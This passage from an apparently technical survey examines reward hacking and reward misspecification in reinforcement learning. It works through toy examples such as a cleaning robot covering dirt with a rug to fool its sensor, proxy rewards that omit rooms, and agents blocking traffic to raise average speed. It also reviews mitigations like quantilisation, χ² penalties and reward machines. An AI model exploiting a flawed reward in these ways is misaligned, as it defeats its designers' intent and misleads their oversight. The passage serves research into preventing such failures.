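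Amodei and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the robot sees its true reward only occasionally. Suppose a person lifts the rug at a random fraction p of the steps and replaces the camera's reading with the true reward. Scrubbing still has a return of 9, while covering has an expected return of 10(1 − p), so scrubbing is better once p exceeds 0.1. In a run of T steps the threshold is 1/T, so an average of just over one check per run is enough to make scrubbing better, however long the run.

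The majority vote assumes that whether a reading is false depends on where the agent is, not on which state the agent is asking about. This assumption fits the shower and closed eyes, but not the rug if people judge from photographs, because a photograph of the rug is misleading wherever the robot sends it from. To judge the rug correctly, people would need to know that there is dirt underneath. Leike and colleagues likewise warn that changes to the agent's own observations can remain a problem when it learns its reward from people.

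The states that the feedback covers also matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a tomato grid in which the true reward function rewards the first visit to each tomato, while the proxy also rewards standing at a sprinkler. The optimal policy under the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. One method tested on this grid kept updating the reward only around the sprinkler, because its policies rarely went anywhere else, and its performance did not improve.

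If the designer knows something about the shape of the true reward, the readings alone may be enough to identify corrupt states. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true reward changes slowly from state to state and that corrupt readings differ sharply from those around them. The designer supplies a distance between states, and two states clash if their readings differ by more than that distance. The method marks states as corrupt one by one, starting with those that clash most, until no clashes remain among the rest.

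The test of the detection method used a 5×5 grid with a goal worth 10 and two corners worth 6 that the sensor reads as 11. A standard learner went to a corner and had an average true return of 48. With the detection method, the return was 64, the same as for a learner trained on the true reward, though it took 1.8 times as many episodes. The method depends on a distance the designer chooses, and it would miss a false reading that is similar to neighbouring readings.

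Another approach is to train the agent first in an environment without the exploit. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) first trained an agent in a tomato garden without a bucket. When the bucket appeared, the agent predicted what policy it would learn with and without each surprising new experience, and discarded the experience if learning from it would lead to a policy that scored worse by the agent's current estimates. It performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. However, this worked only when the agent scored the policies with a model that tracked the real condition of the tomatoes, and a designer with such a model could already avoid the bucket problem without this method.

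### Choosing at random among good options

Without extra evidence, an agent can still avoid relying entirely on the highest reading. Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, in which the agent picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, then stays there. A robot using this method would look for many states with high readings, and if only the shower's reading were false, it would probably pick another state.

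Suppose there are n states, at most q of them are corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states reads δ or more. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most q/((1 − δ)n), and otherwise earns at least δ per step. Its expected true reward per step is at least

δ·(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).

This guarantee is largest at δ = 1 − √(q/n), where it equals (1 − √(q/n))². The agent gets at least 0.94 per step if one state in a thousand is corrupt, and at least 0.64 if one in 25 is.

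Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid with one corrupt tile, which read 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1, so high rewards were rarer than the guarantee requires. All three thresholds they used select the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt one, so a random choice should give about the same true reward at each. These are the averages over 100 runs, next to the figure that a random choice would give and the result for Q-learning, a standard algorithm:

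| Goal tiles | Random choice | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.009 |

With two or four goals, the results are close to what the definition predicts and far better than Q-learning's. With one goal, they are well below the prediction at the two higher thresholds, so the agent must have chosen the corrupt tile much more than half the time.

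In tasks where the agent can't just pick a state and stay there, it has to choose among policies, and a careless random choice can favour the exploit. In the ten-step world with the rug, the robot has three actions (scrub, cover and wait), and nothing it does after cleaning or covering has any effect. Among the action sequences with a sensor return of at least 9, there are 3⁸ in which the robot scrubs on the first two steps and 5 × 3⁸ in which it lays the rug on the first or second step. A robot that picked one of these sequences at random would clean the floor only one time in six.

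The general version of quantilisation therefore chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states. This approach would treat the rug example's covered floor and clean floor as two options, however many sequences lead to each, so the robot would clean half the time. Everitt and colleagues call the general version impractical because it has to estimate the value of every policy before choosing one.

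## Rewards that leave items out or weight them wrongly

A reward function can make an unintended policy optimal if the designer leaves out something that matters or gives it the wrong weight, even when every sensor is accurate and there is no loop to exploit. Skalse and colleagues illustrate both errors using a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

A policy here is just a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight. Each room carries a reward of zero or more, and the return is the sum over the rooms cleaned. These are the returns of all eight policies under five reward functions, with the rooms in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen:

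| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

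### Safe and unsafe omissions

Suppose the true reward for cleaning three rooms is [1, 1, 1], but the designer forgets the kitchen and writes [1, 1, 0]. A policy that scores higher than another under this proxy cleans more of the other two rooms. The lower-scoring policy can make up the difference only by cleaning the kitchen, which is worth 1, so it can at best tie under the true reward, and the proxy never reverses a true preference.

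If the designer also forgets the bedroom and writes [1, 0, 0], the proxy ranks cleaning the attic (return 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (return 0). The true returns are 1 and 2, respectively, so the ranking is backwards.

If the designer writes [1, 1, 1], the proxy counts rooms and ignores differences between them. This is safe as long as cleaning more rooms is always at least as good as cleaning fewer. The closest comparison is between the two least valuable rooms and the most valuable one. With true values [1, 1.5, 2], the attic and bedroom together are worth 2.5 and the kitchen is worth 2, so the proxy ranks them correctly. It ranks them incorrectly if the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, as with true values [1, 1.5, 3].

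Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a designer can omit details if all of them together matter less than any included detail. This works when the included rooms have equal rewards, but not in general. Suppose the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.2, 0.5], and the proxy omits the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, so the rule allows omitting it. But the proxy ranks the bedroom alone (1.2) above the attic and kitchen together (1), whose true value is 1.5. The omitted rooms together must be worth no more than the smallest gap between two different returns under the proxy, which is only 0.2 here.

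In larger houses, smaller differences in value between rooms can make counting rooms unsafe. In a house with three rooms, two worth 1 each, counting rooms is safe until the third is worth more than 2. In a house with ten rooms, five worth 1 each and five worth slightly more, it is safe only until the better rooms are worth more than 1.25 each, because at 1.25 four of them are worth as much as five of the others.

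### When the error changes what the robot does

The rewards [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1.5, 3] for cleaning three rooms are a hackable pair because they put two policies, cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning only the other two rooms, in strictly opposite order. This causes no harm when the robot is free to clean every room, because it does so under either reward and never has to choose between those two policies.

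A limited battery can force that choice. If the attic and bedroom take an hour each, the kitchen takes two hours, and the battery lasts two hours, the robot can clean either the attic and bedroom or only the kitchen. Under [1, 1, 1] it cleans the attic and bedroom, for a true return of 2.5, when cleaning the kitchen would have returned 3. The reward function is just as wrong without the battery limit, but the error has no effect then because cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards.

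An unhackable proxy does not guarantee a good result either, because it can leave policies tied. Under [1, 1, 0], cleaning the kitchen does not change the proxy return, so a robot that cleans only the other two rooms is optimal and has a true return of 2 out of 3. If both the proxy and the true reward subtract 0.1 for the energy used to clean each room, skipping only the kitchen becomes the sole optimal policy under the proxy. The pair also becomes hackable, because skipping the kitchen raises the proxy return from 1.7 to 1.8 but lowers the true return from 2.7 to 1.8.

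Ties can cause larger losses than reversals. If the battery lasts long enough for any two rooms, [1, 1, 1] gives all three pairs of rooms the same return. With true values [1, 1.5, 2], the robot may clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, instead of the bedroom and kitchen, worth 3.5. This loss of 1 point under a safe proxy is twice its loss with the two-hour battery under an unsafe one.

### Why random policies leave no safe proxies

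Both examples are safe only if the robot cleans each room with certainty or not at all. Suppose it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], this policy has an expected return of 0.5, compared with 0 for cleaning only the kitchen. Under the true reward [1, 1, 1], the expected returns are 0.5 and 1, so the pair is hackable. The room-counting proxy fails in the same way when the true values are [1, 1.5, 2]. Cleaning the attic for certain and the bedroom half the time has an expected return of 1.5 under the proxy, compared with 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, but its expected true return is 1.75, compared with 2 for the kitchen.

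Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

The proof is short if the robot may toss a coin before the run to choose between policies. Two unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst one, so both can be rescaled to give the worst a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. Suppose a policy were then worth 0.4 under one reward and 0.6 under the other. A robot that picks the best or worst policy with equal probability has a value of 0.5 under both. One reward would rank the coin toss above that policy and the other would rank it below, which is a reversal. So every policy must have the same rescaled value under both rewards, which makes the rankings the same.

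A policy that randomises afresh at each step needs a different argument. Each policy can again be plotted as a point by its visit counts. If these points fill a region of a plane, policies of equal value lie on straight, parallel contour lines, because value is linear in visit counts. A second reward function has its own set of parallel contour lines on the same plane.

If the two sets of lines run in different directions, the two lines through a policy in the middle of the patch divide its surroundings into four wedges. Moving into one wedge raises both values, and moving into the opposite wedge lowers both. In the other two wedges, one value rises while the other falls, so any policy there forms a reversed pair with the one in the middle. These two wedges disappear only if the two sets of lines coincide and both slopes rise in the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank all policies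 alike.

The argument needs only a small region of policies with no gaps, so it still applies if the designer considers only policies whose proxy return is within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove both cases. A proxy that passes this test can differ from the true reward only in ways that leave every comparison between policies unchanged, such as multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding a constant in an endless task, or adding a potential-based bonus.

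The same geometry explains why rounding rewards is risky. Suppose a dirty floor is worth 0, an acceptable one 4 and a spotless one 10, and the proxy gives 1 for an acceptable or spotless floor and 0 for a dirty one. A method that always leaves the floor acceptable scores 1 under the proxy and 4 under the true reward. A method that leaves it dirty or spotless with equal probability averages 0.5 under the proxy and 5 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse method higher. Skalse and colleagues make this point with a smooth hump as the true reward and a step function as the proxy.

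### Finite sets of policies

If the robot has only finitely many policies, the map contains scattered points, and the wedges between crossing contour lines may be empty. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite set of policies whose visit counts are not all the same, there is a safe proxy, meaning a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the original and ranks the policies differently.

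Gradually changing the rewards until two policies first become tied gives a reward function that is unhackable with the original, because a tie does not reverse their ranking. If the rewards start at [1, 1.5, 2] and only the kitchen's reward rises, the first tie comes at 2.5, when cleaning the kitchen alone earns as much as cleaning both the attic and the bedroom. So [1, 1.5, 2.5] is unhackable with [1, 1.5, 2], but any higher kitchen reward would reverse the ranking of those two policies and make the pair hackable.

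The designer's choice is still limited, because the policies' visit counts are related to one another. Skalse and colleagues show this in a world with two states, 0 and 1. At each step the agent chooses which state to be in next, the run starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four policies without randomness, with these visit counts:

| Policy | In 0, stay | In 0, move | In 1, move | In 1, stay |
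|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four policies can be put in strict order in 24 ways. Using a computer search, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The table explains why. Adding the top two rows gives the same counts as adding 1.5 times the third row to 0.5 times the fourth, so whatever the rewards are,

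J(go to 0) + J(go to 1) = 1.5·J(stay) + 0.5·J(move).

The average value of the two "go" policies therefore lies between the values of staying and moving, three times as close to staying. That rules out the eight orders in which both "go" policies rank above the other two or both rank below them. It also rules out four of the orders in which "go" policies alternate with the other two, such as go to 0 > move > go to 1 > stay, because the average would then be closer to moving than to staying. This leaves 12 orders.

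The equation also limits which policies a designer can make equal in value. In the order go to 0 < stay < go to 1 < move, the bottom two can be tied without disturbing the rest. Rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1 for the four columns do this, giving the policies values of 1, 1, 3 and 5. But no reward can tie the middle two and keep the others in place, because if staying and going to 1 were equal, going to 0 would be worth the average of staying and moving. That is more than staying is worth, so going to 0 could not come last.

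### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of a hackable pair is "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return counts against the proxy just as much as the reverse, even though a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. They still worry about simple policies of this kind, because a robot may find one early in training. The designer would see good behaviour and come to trust the proxy, but the behaviour would then get worse as the proxy return kept rising.

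The paper suggests two ways to relax the definition: count only reversals in which the true values differ by more than some margin, or weight each reversal by how likely it is to occur during training. It doesn't work out either one.

They also draw the practical lesson that rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that these rewards are hackable, but it doesn't follow that optimizing them is unsafe, as the robot without a battery limit shows. They themselves point out that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

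### Judging a proxy by ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement clearly too restrictive and replace it. They argue that a designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast and leaves the cars behind them stuck.

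Their definition starts from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, so a merely mediocre result doesn't count.

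The proxy [1, 0, 0], which rewards only cleaning the attic, can pass this test. For example, the base policy could be a person who cleans all three rooms on 45% of days, none on 45%, only the attic on 5%, and only the bedroom and kitchen on 5%. Because the person usually cleans every room or none, the proxy's correlation with the true reward [1, 1, 1] is 0.91. But a robot that cleans only the attic every day gets the highest possible proxy return. Its true return is 1, while the person averages 1.5, so this also counts as hacking under the new definition.

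The definition leads to a bound on how much true reward a new policy can lose. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them x (true) and y (proxy). Then y = r·x + z, where z is the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward and has variance 1 − r². When the policy changes, the average of z can move away from 0, but by no more than √((1 − r²)χ²), where

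χ² = Σ μ(s,a)²/μ_base(s,a) − 1

and μ stands for a policy's visit counts, scaled to add up to 1. This number is large when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with each gain over the base policy measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective by subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy return, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. For the house, λ is 0.21, and the numbers are:

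| Policy | Proxy return | χ² | Guaranteed true return | Actual true return | Penalised proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's habits | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Attic only | 1 | 19 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.09 |
| All three rooms | 1 | 1.22 | 2.35 | 3 | 0.77 |
| The person's attic days | 1 | 1 | 2.42 | 2.8 | 0.79 |

In the last row, the robot cleans the attic every day and does the rest as often as the person does on days when they clean the attic. That policy has the highest penalised return of all. It is slightly worse than cleaning everything, but the penalty makes the robot clean the kitchen nine days in ten, even though the original reward leaves the kitchen out.

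The robot learns about the kitchen from the person's habits, so how well the method works depends on those habits. If the person never cleaned only the attic, χ² would be infinite for that policy and the bound would give no information about it. The designer also needs true rewards for a sample of ordinary behaviour to calculate r. And the bound can be negative for every policy except the base policy, in which case it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

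Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulators, two of which match the errors in this section closely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. These are the median true returns over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands:

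| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone led to hacking every time, which adding the penalty prevented. In traffic and glucose control, the penalised policy closed over 80% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic it closed only 11%. In the tomato grid, it did better than the policy trained on the true reward, so the latter cannot have been optimal. These figures somewhat overstate the penalty's practical benefit, because they come from whichever penalty strength tested did best on the true reward, and a designer who needs a proxy can't make that comparison.

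A penalty on differences in actions alone, which is common in training language models, did worse in all four. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Visit counts reflect the change in glucose because they include the states.

### What happens to an omitted attribute

The pandemic result suggests that leaving an item out of the reward can do more damage than neglecting that item would. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world in which people value several attributes, limited resources constrain those attributes, and the proxy reward covers only some of them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting state.

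As Skalse and colleagues summarise the conditions, they include decreasing marginal utility, so that each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and increasing opportunity cost, so that each further unit takes more away from the others. A house can meet both. Let each room have a cleanliness level c, which takes c² minutes of work, with 48 minutes to share out. The true utility is the sum of ln c over the three rooms, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. One series of changes, each of which raises the proxy, goes as follows:

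| Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.29 | 4 | 2.359 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.773 | 4.16 |
| 4.69 | 4.69 | 2 | 3.091 | 3.78 |
| 4.90 | 4.90 | 0.2 | 3.177 | 1.57 |
| 4.90 | 4.90 | 0.01 | 3.178 | −1.43 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the robot shifts work from the bedroom to the neglected attic. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by taking time from the kitchen. The last step raises the proxy by less than 0.001 but lowers true utility by 3 points, and further steps would lower true utility without limit.

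The loss is unlimited because ln c has no lower limit as c approaches 0. If a filthy kitchen could lower the score by at most 3 points, using the proxy could never lose more than 3 points either. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) similarly took the theorem to mean that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. The meta-reviewer questioned whether the results apply to current real-world settings and found the conditions hard to interpret. The theorem explains well how omitting an item from the reward leads to its neglect, but the size of the harm depends on how bad neglect can get.

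The proof assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can gain from the agent's work if a person revises the proxy at regular intervals. In the table, a person who looked at the house after the second row could add the kitchen to the reward before the robot took any time away from that room.

### When the optimum is a catastrophe

Most theorems about proxies don't distinguish between losing half a point to a battery and losing everything of value, both of which fall short of the true optimum. Three researchers try to distinguish them in two papers from 2026.

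In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare a robot with random controls to a highly capable robot that maximises a random reward function. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second would be harmful because it is competent enough to rearrange the world to suit its reward function, and almost any such arrangement would be terrible for people. The authors call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the levels these two robots reach.

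They then ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for its optimum to stay above the threshold. Their lower bound is

bits needed ≥ D/p.

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold is above what an agent gets by optimising a random reward.

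In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0). If 1% of outcomes are safe and the threshold is 0.9, D is about 5.5 bits. When the agent can reach every outcome, p is 1 and the bound is only 5.5 bits. If each outcome is reachable in one environment out of a thousand, the bound is 5,500 bits, and at one in a billion it is about 690 megabytes. The bound grows because the designer writes the reward before knowing which outcomes will be reachable. The reward has to identify a safe outcome in each case, and each case needs its own information.

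This bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the designer can't infer one from another. The three-room house doesn't meet this assumption, since three numbers fix the values of all eight policies. Marklund and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which outcomes in the same group have equal rewards, and p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that p would still be tiny, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are reachable in exactly the same environments. That is doubtful for a group such as "the house is clean and nothing is broken". A robot could reach some such outcome almost anywhere, even if each exact arrangement of the furniture is possible in only a few houses. Whether safe rewards need an impractical amount of information depends largely on this assumption about reachability.

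They also assume that the agent finds the exact optimum. They prove that, with a suitable limit on how hard the agent optimises, some proxy containing very little information does better than a random policy.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, refine the two reference levels. The baseline value V∅ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, formally the one with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

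V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅.

So η is the fraction of the existing benefits that the agent has undone. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people slightly below the baseline, so its η is close to 0.

The worked example is a 48 × 48 grid with one spot people want to be near and another they want to avoid. People have already moved the state close to the good spot and keep moving it closer. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to people's wishes is as likely to pass near the bad spot as the good one. An agent with a performance of 3.9 has undone half of the benefits.

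Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would call anything on this grid a catastrophe, and use the building game Minecraft as a more convincing case. A randomly drawn Minecraft world has no buildings or parks, so falling to the orthogonal value means losing the whole city. A malicious agent could do worse, for example by building a city of giant spiders for a designer who is terrified of them. The definition depends on the programming language used to measure description length. Marklund and colleagues can construct languages in which the best city has the shortest description, but they dismiss these as pathological.

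By this standard, the same policy can be helpful in one house and catastrophic in another. The robot with the two-hour battery cleans the attic and bedroom for a true return of 2.5, when the kitchen would have given 3. A house that nobody looks after, worth 0, stands in for the orthogonal value. If the family would otherwise have cleaned only the attic, the baseline is 1 and the robot is an improvement. If they cleaned all three rooms until they bought the robot, the baseline is 5.5 and the return has fallen by more than half. In both houses, the robot's return is 0.5 below that of its best policy.

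## Preferences that no per-step reward can express

In most of the problems so far, different reward values would have made the intended policy optimal. In some problems, no values will, because of limits on what the reward can depend on. Nearly all the rewards so far have been Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

### Making one policy optimal

If the designer wants one particular policy, and it uses no randomness, a per-step reward can make it optimal as long as the run has a fixed length or never ends. The reward is 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. A robot that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most any robot can earn. Any other optimal policy differs from it only in states that neither policy reaches.

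This reward can fail if the robot can end the run. In the corridor with two exits, a step right earns 1 and a step left earns 0. At γ = 0.9, walking right to the good exit earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44, but alternating right and left forever earns 5.26. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that avoids this by giving 0 for the policy's action and −1 for any other.

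Either version requires the designer to know the policy already, so the agent has nothing left to work out. Such a reward may also rank the other policies badly. In the one-square world, suppose the robot earns 1 for sucking when the floor is dirty and for waiting when it is clean. Alternating between sucking and dumping then has a return of 5, while cleaning the floor and continuing to suck has a return of 1, even though it keeps the floor clean. Skalse and Abate ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because learners in complex environments often can't find the best policy.

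### Two rooms and two cloths

A robot wipes surfaces in a kitchen and a bathroom. At each of ten steps, a coin toss decides which room the robot is in, and the robot uses cloth A or cloth B. The owner wants the same cloth used in both rooms and doesn't mind which. If the state is just the room, there are four deterministic policies: AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is the kitchen cloth and the second is the bathroom cloth.

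The robot visits each room five times on average under every policy, so

J(AA) = 5·R(kitchen, A) + 5·R(bathroom, A),

and likewise for the others. Adding J(AA) and J(BB) counts each of the four possible rewards five times, and so does adding J(AB) and J(BA). Hence

J(AA) + J(BB) = J(AB) + J(BA),

whatever the rewards are. If both matching policies were better than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No reward on room and cloth can therefore rank the policies as the owner does. The proof also works with discounting or if one room comes up more often, because the robot still has no influence over the visits.

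This equation is stricter than the one that ruled out half the orders in the earlier two-state world. It allows only 8 of the 24 strict orders, and in each of these the worst policy uses the opposite cloth from the best policy in each room. For example, a reward that makes AA the only best policy makes BB the worst.

That may do no harm. If the designer gives 1 point for each use of cloth A, the returns are 10 for AA, 5 for each mixed policy and 0 for BB. The robot always uses A, and the owner is satisfied. But if someone removes cloth A from the kitchen, the robot must choose between BA and BB. It picks BA, even though it could still use B in both rooms.

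A per-step reward can express this preference if the state also includes the last cloth used. The designer can then give 1 point whenever the robot uses the same cloth as on the previous step. AA and BB both have a return of 9. A mixed policy earns a point only when the same room comes up twice in a row, so its expected return is 4.5. With this reward, the robot uses B everywhere if cloth A is missing from the kitchen.

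The proof no longer applies because the robot influences part of the state. For example, the robot's uses of A in the bathroom that come just after another use of A average 4.5 under AA and zero under BB. They average 2.25 under BA and zero under AB, so the sum is 4.5 for AA and BB but 2.25 for BA and AB.

### Finding a reward for a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study the question in general. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises the reward she gives him. Alice can define her task in one of three ways:

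- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some of them unranked;
- a partial ordering of runs of a given length, such as preferring runs that reach a goal safely within thirty steps.

For each type, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has the same structure as the cloths, except that the agent must take different actions in the two states. Another is a grid in which the agent can choose any direction but must always move in it. If going left everywhere and going up everywhere are both optimal from every square, then left and up are both optimal moves in each square, so a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is also optimal.

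Some environments have no such task, which is consistent with the theorem. In a house with one room and two cloths, for example, the acceptable set can only be A, B or both, and a reward can make any of these optimal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as if every environment had such a task.

When a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues can find it efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure is:

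1. Compute the visit counts of each acceptable policy and of its neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns, and require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
3. Require that value to exceed each neighbour's value by at least ε, and make ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is positive, output the rewards. Otherwise, report that no suitable reward exists.

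Checking the neighbours is enough, because if some unacceptable policy did at least as well as an acceptable one, the designer could change the acceptable policy into the unacceptable one a state at a time without lowering the value. The first unacceptable policy along the way would be a neighbour that violated step 3. For the cloths, the acceptable policies are AA and BB, and their neighbours are AB and BA. The equation relating the four values means ε can't be above 0, so the procedure shows that no suitable reward exists.

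Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement that lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as they are all better than the rest. Suppose the owner objects only to using B in both rooms. No reward can make exactly the other three policies optimal, because if AB and BA are both optimal, so is BB. But a reward of 1 point for each use of A gives AA a return of 10, AB and BA returns of 5 each, and BB a return of 0.

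To see how common the problem is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But a random set of policies is a poor model of what people want, so these shares don't show how often a designer would run into the problem.

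The procedure also works only if the environment is known. Abel and colleagues extend it to look for one reward that works in several environments, but such a reward may not exist even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

### Reward machines

Adding the last cloth to the state is a special case of a general method, the reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed it in 2018 and develop it in *Reward Machines* (2020). A reward machine has a finite number of internal states. It moves between them when certain events occur, and its internal state determines how the agent is rewarded.

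Suppose a robot must clean the kitchen and the bathroom exactly once each. At each step it cleans one of them or waits, and the environment doesn't record what it has already cleaned. Let the reward be k for cleaning the kitchen and b for cleaning the bathroom. Cleaning the kitchen and then the bathroom beats cleaning the kitchen twice only if b > k. Cleaning the bathroom and then the kitchen beats cleaning the bathroom twice only if k > b. Both can't be true, but a reward machine with five states solves the problem:

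| Machine state | If the robot cleans the kitchen | If the robot cleans the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither done | Go to "kitchen done", reward 0 | Go to "bathroom done", reward 0 |
| Kitchen done | Go to "spoiled", reward 0 | Go to "both done", reward 1 |
| Bathroom done | Go to "both done", reward 1 | Go to "spoiled", reward 0 |
| Both done | Go to "spoiled", reward −1 | Go to "spoiled", reward −1 |
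| Spoiled | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

Waiting has no effect and gives no reward. Without discounting, the return is 1 if the robot has cleaned each room exactly once by the end of the run, and 0 otherwise.

The robot's policy must also be able to depend on the machine's state, because the environment state alone doesn't determine which room the robot should clean next. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat each pair of an environment state and a machine state as one state of a larger MDP. The reward is Markov in that MDP, so the usual algorithms and theorems apply.

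The larger MDP can have many more states than the original. A machine for n rooms needs a state for every possible set of finished rooms, plus the spoiled one, so ten rooms require 1,025 states. The rewards may also be too rare for easy learning. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes between tasks that reward the steps that advance the machine and tasks that don't. The machine above gives no reward for the first room. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a way to derive shaping rewards from the machine automatically.

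A reward machine with one state is an ordinary Markov reward, and one with any finite number of states still can't count without limit, so it can't check whether the robot has cleaned both rooms equally often for runs of every length.

A designer can also choose the wrong machine. Suppose the designer makes the machine return to "neither done" after the robot cleans the second room, so that the robot will clean again the next day. If nothing makes the robot wait until then, it can earn a point every two steps by cleaning rooms that are already clean.

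### The reward hypothesis

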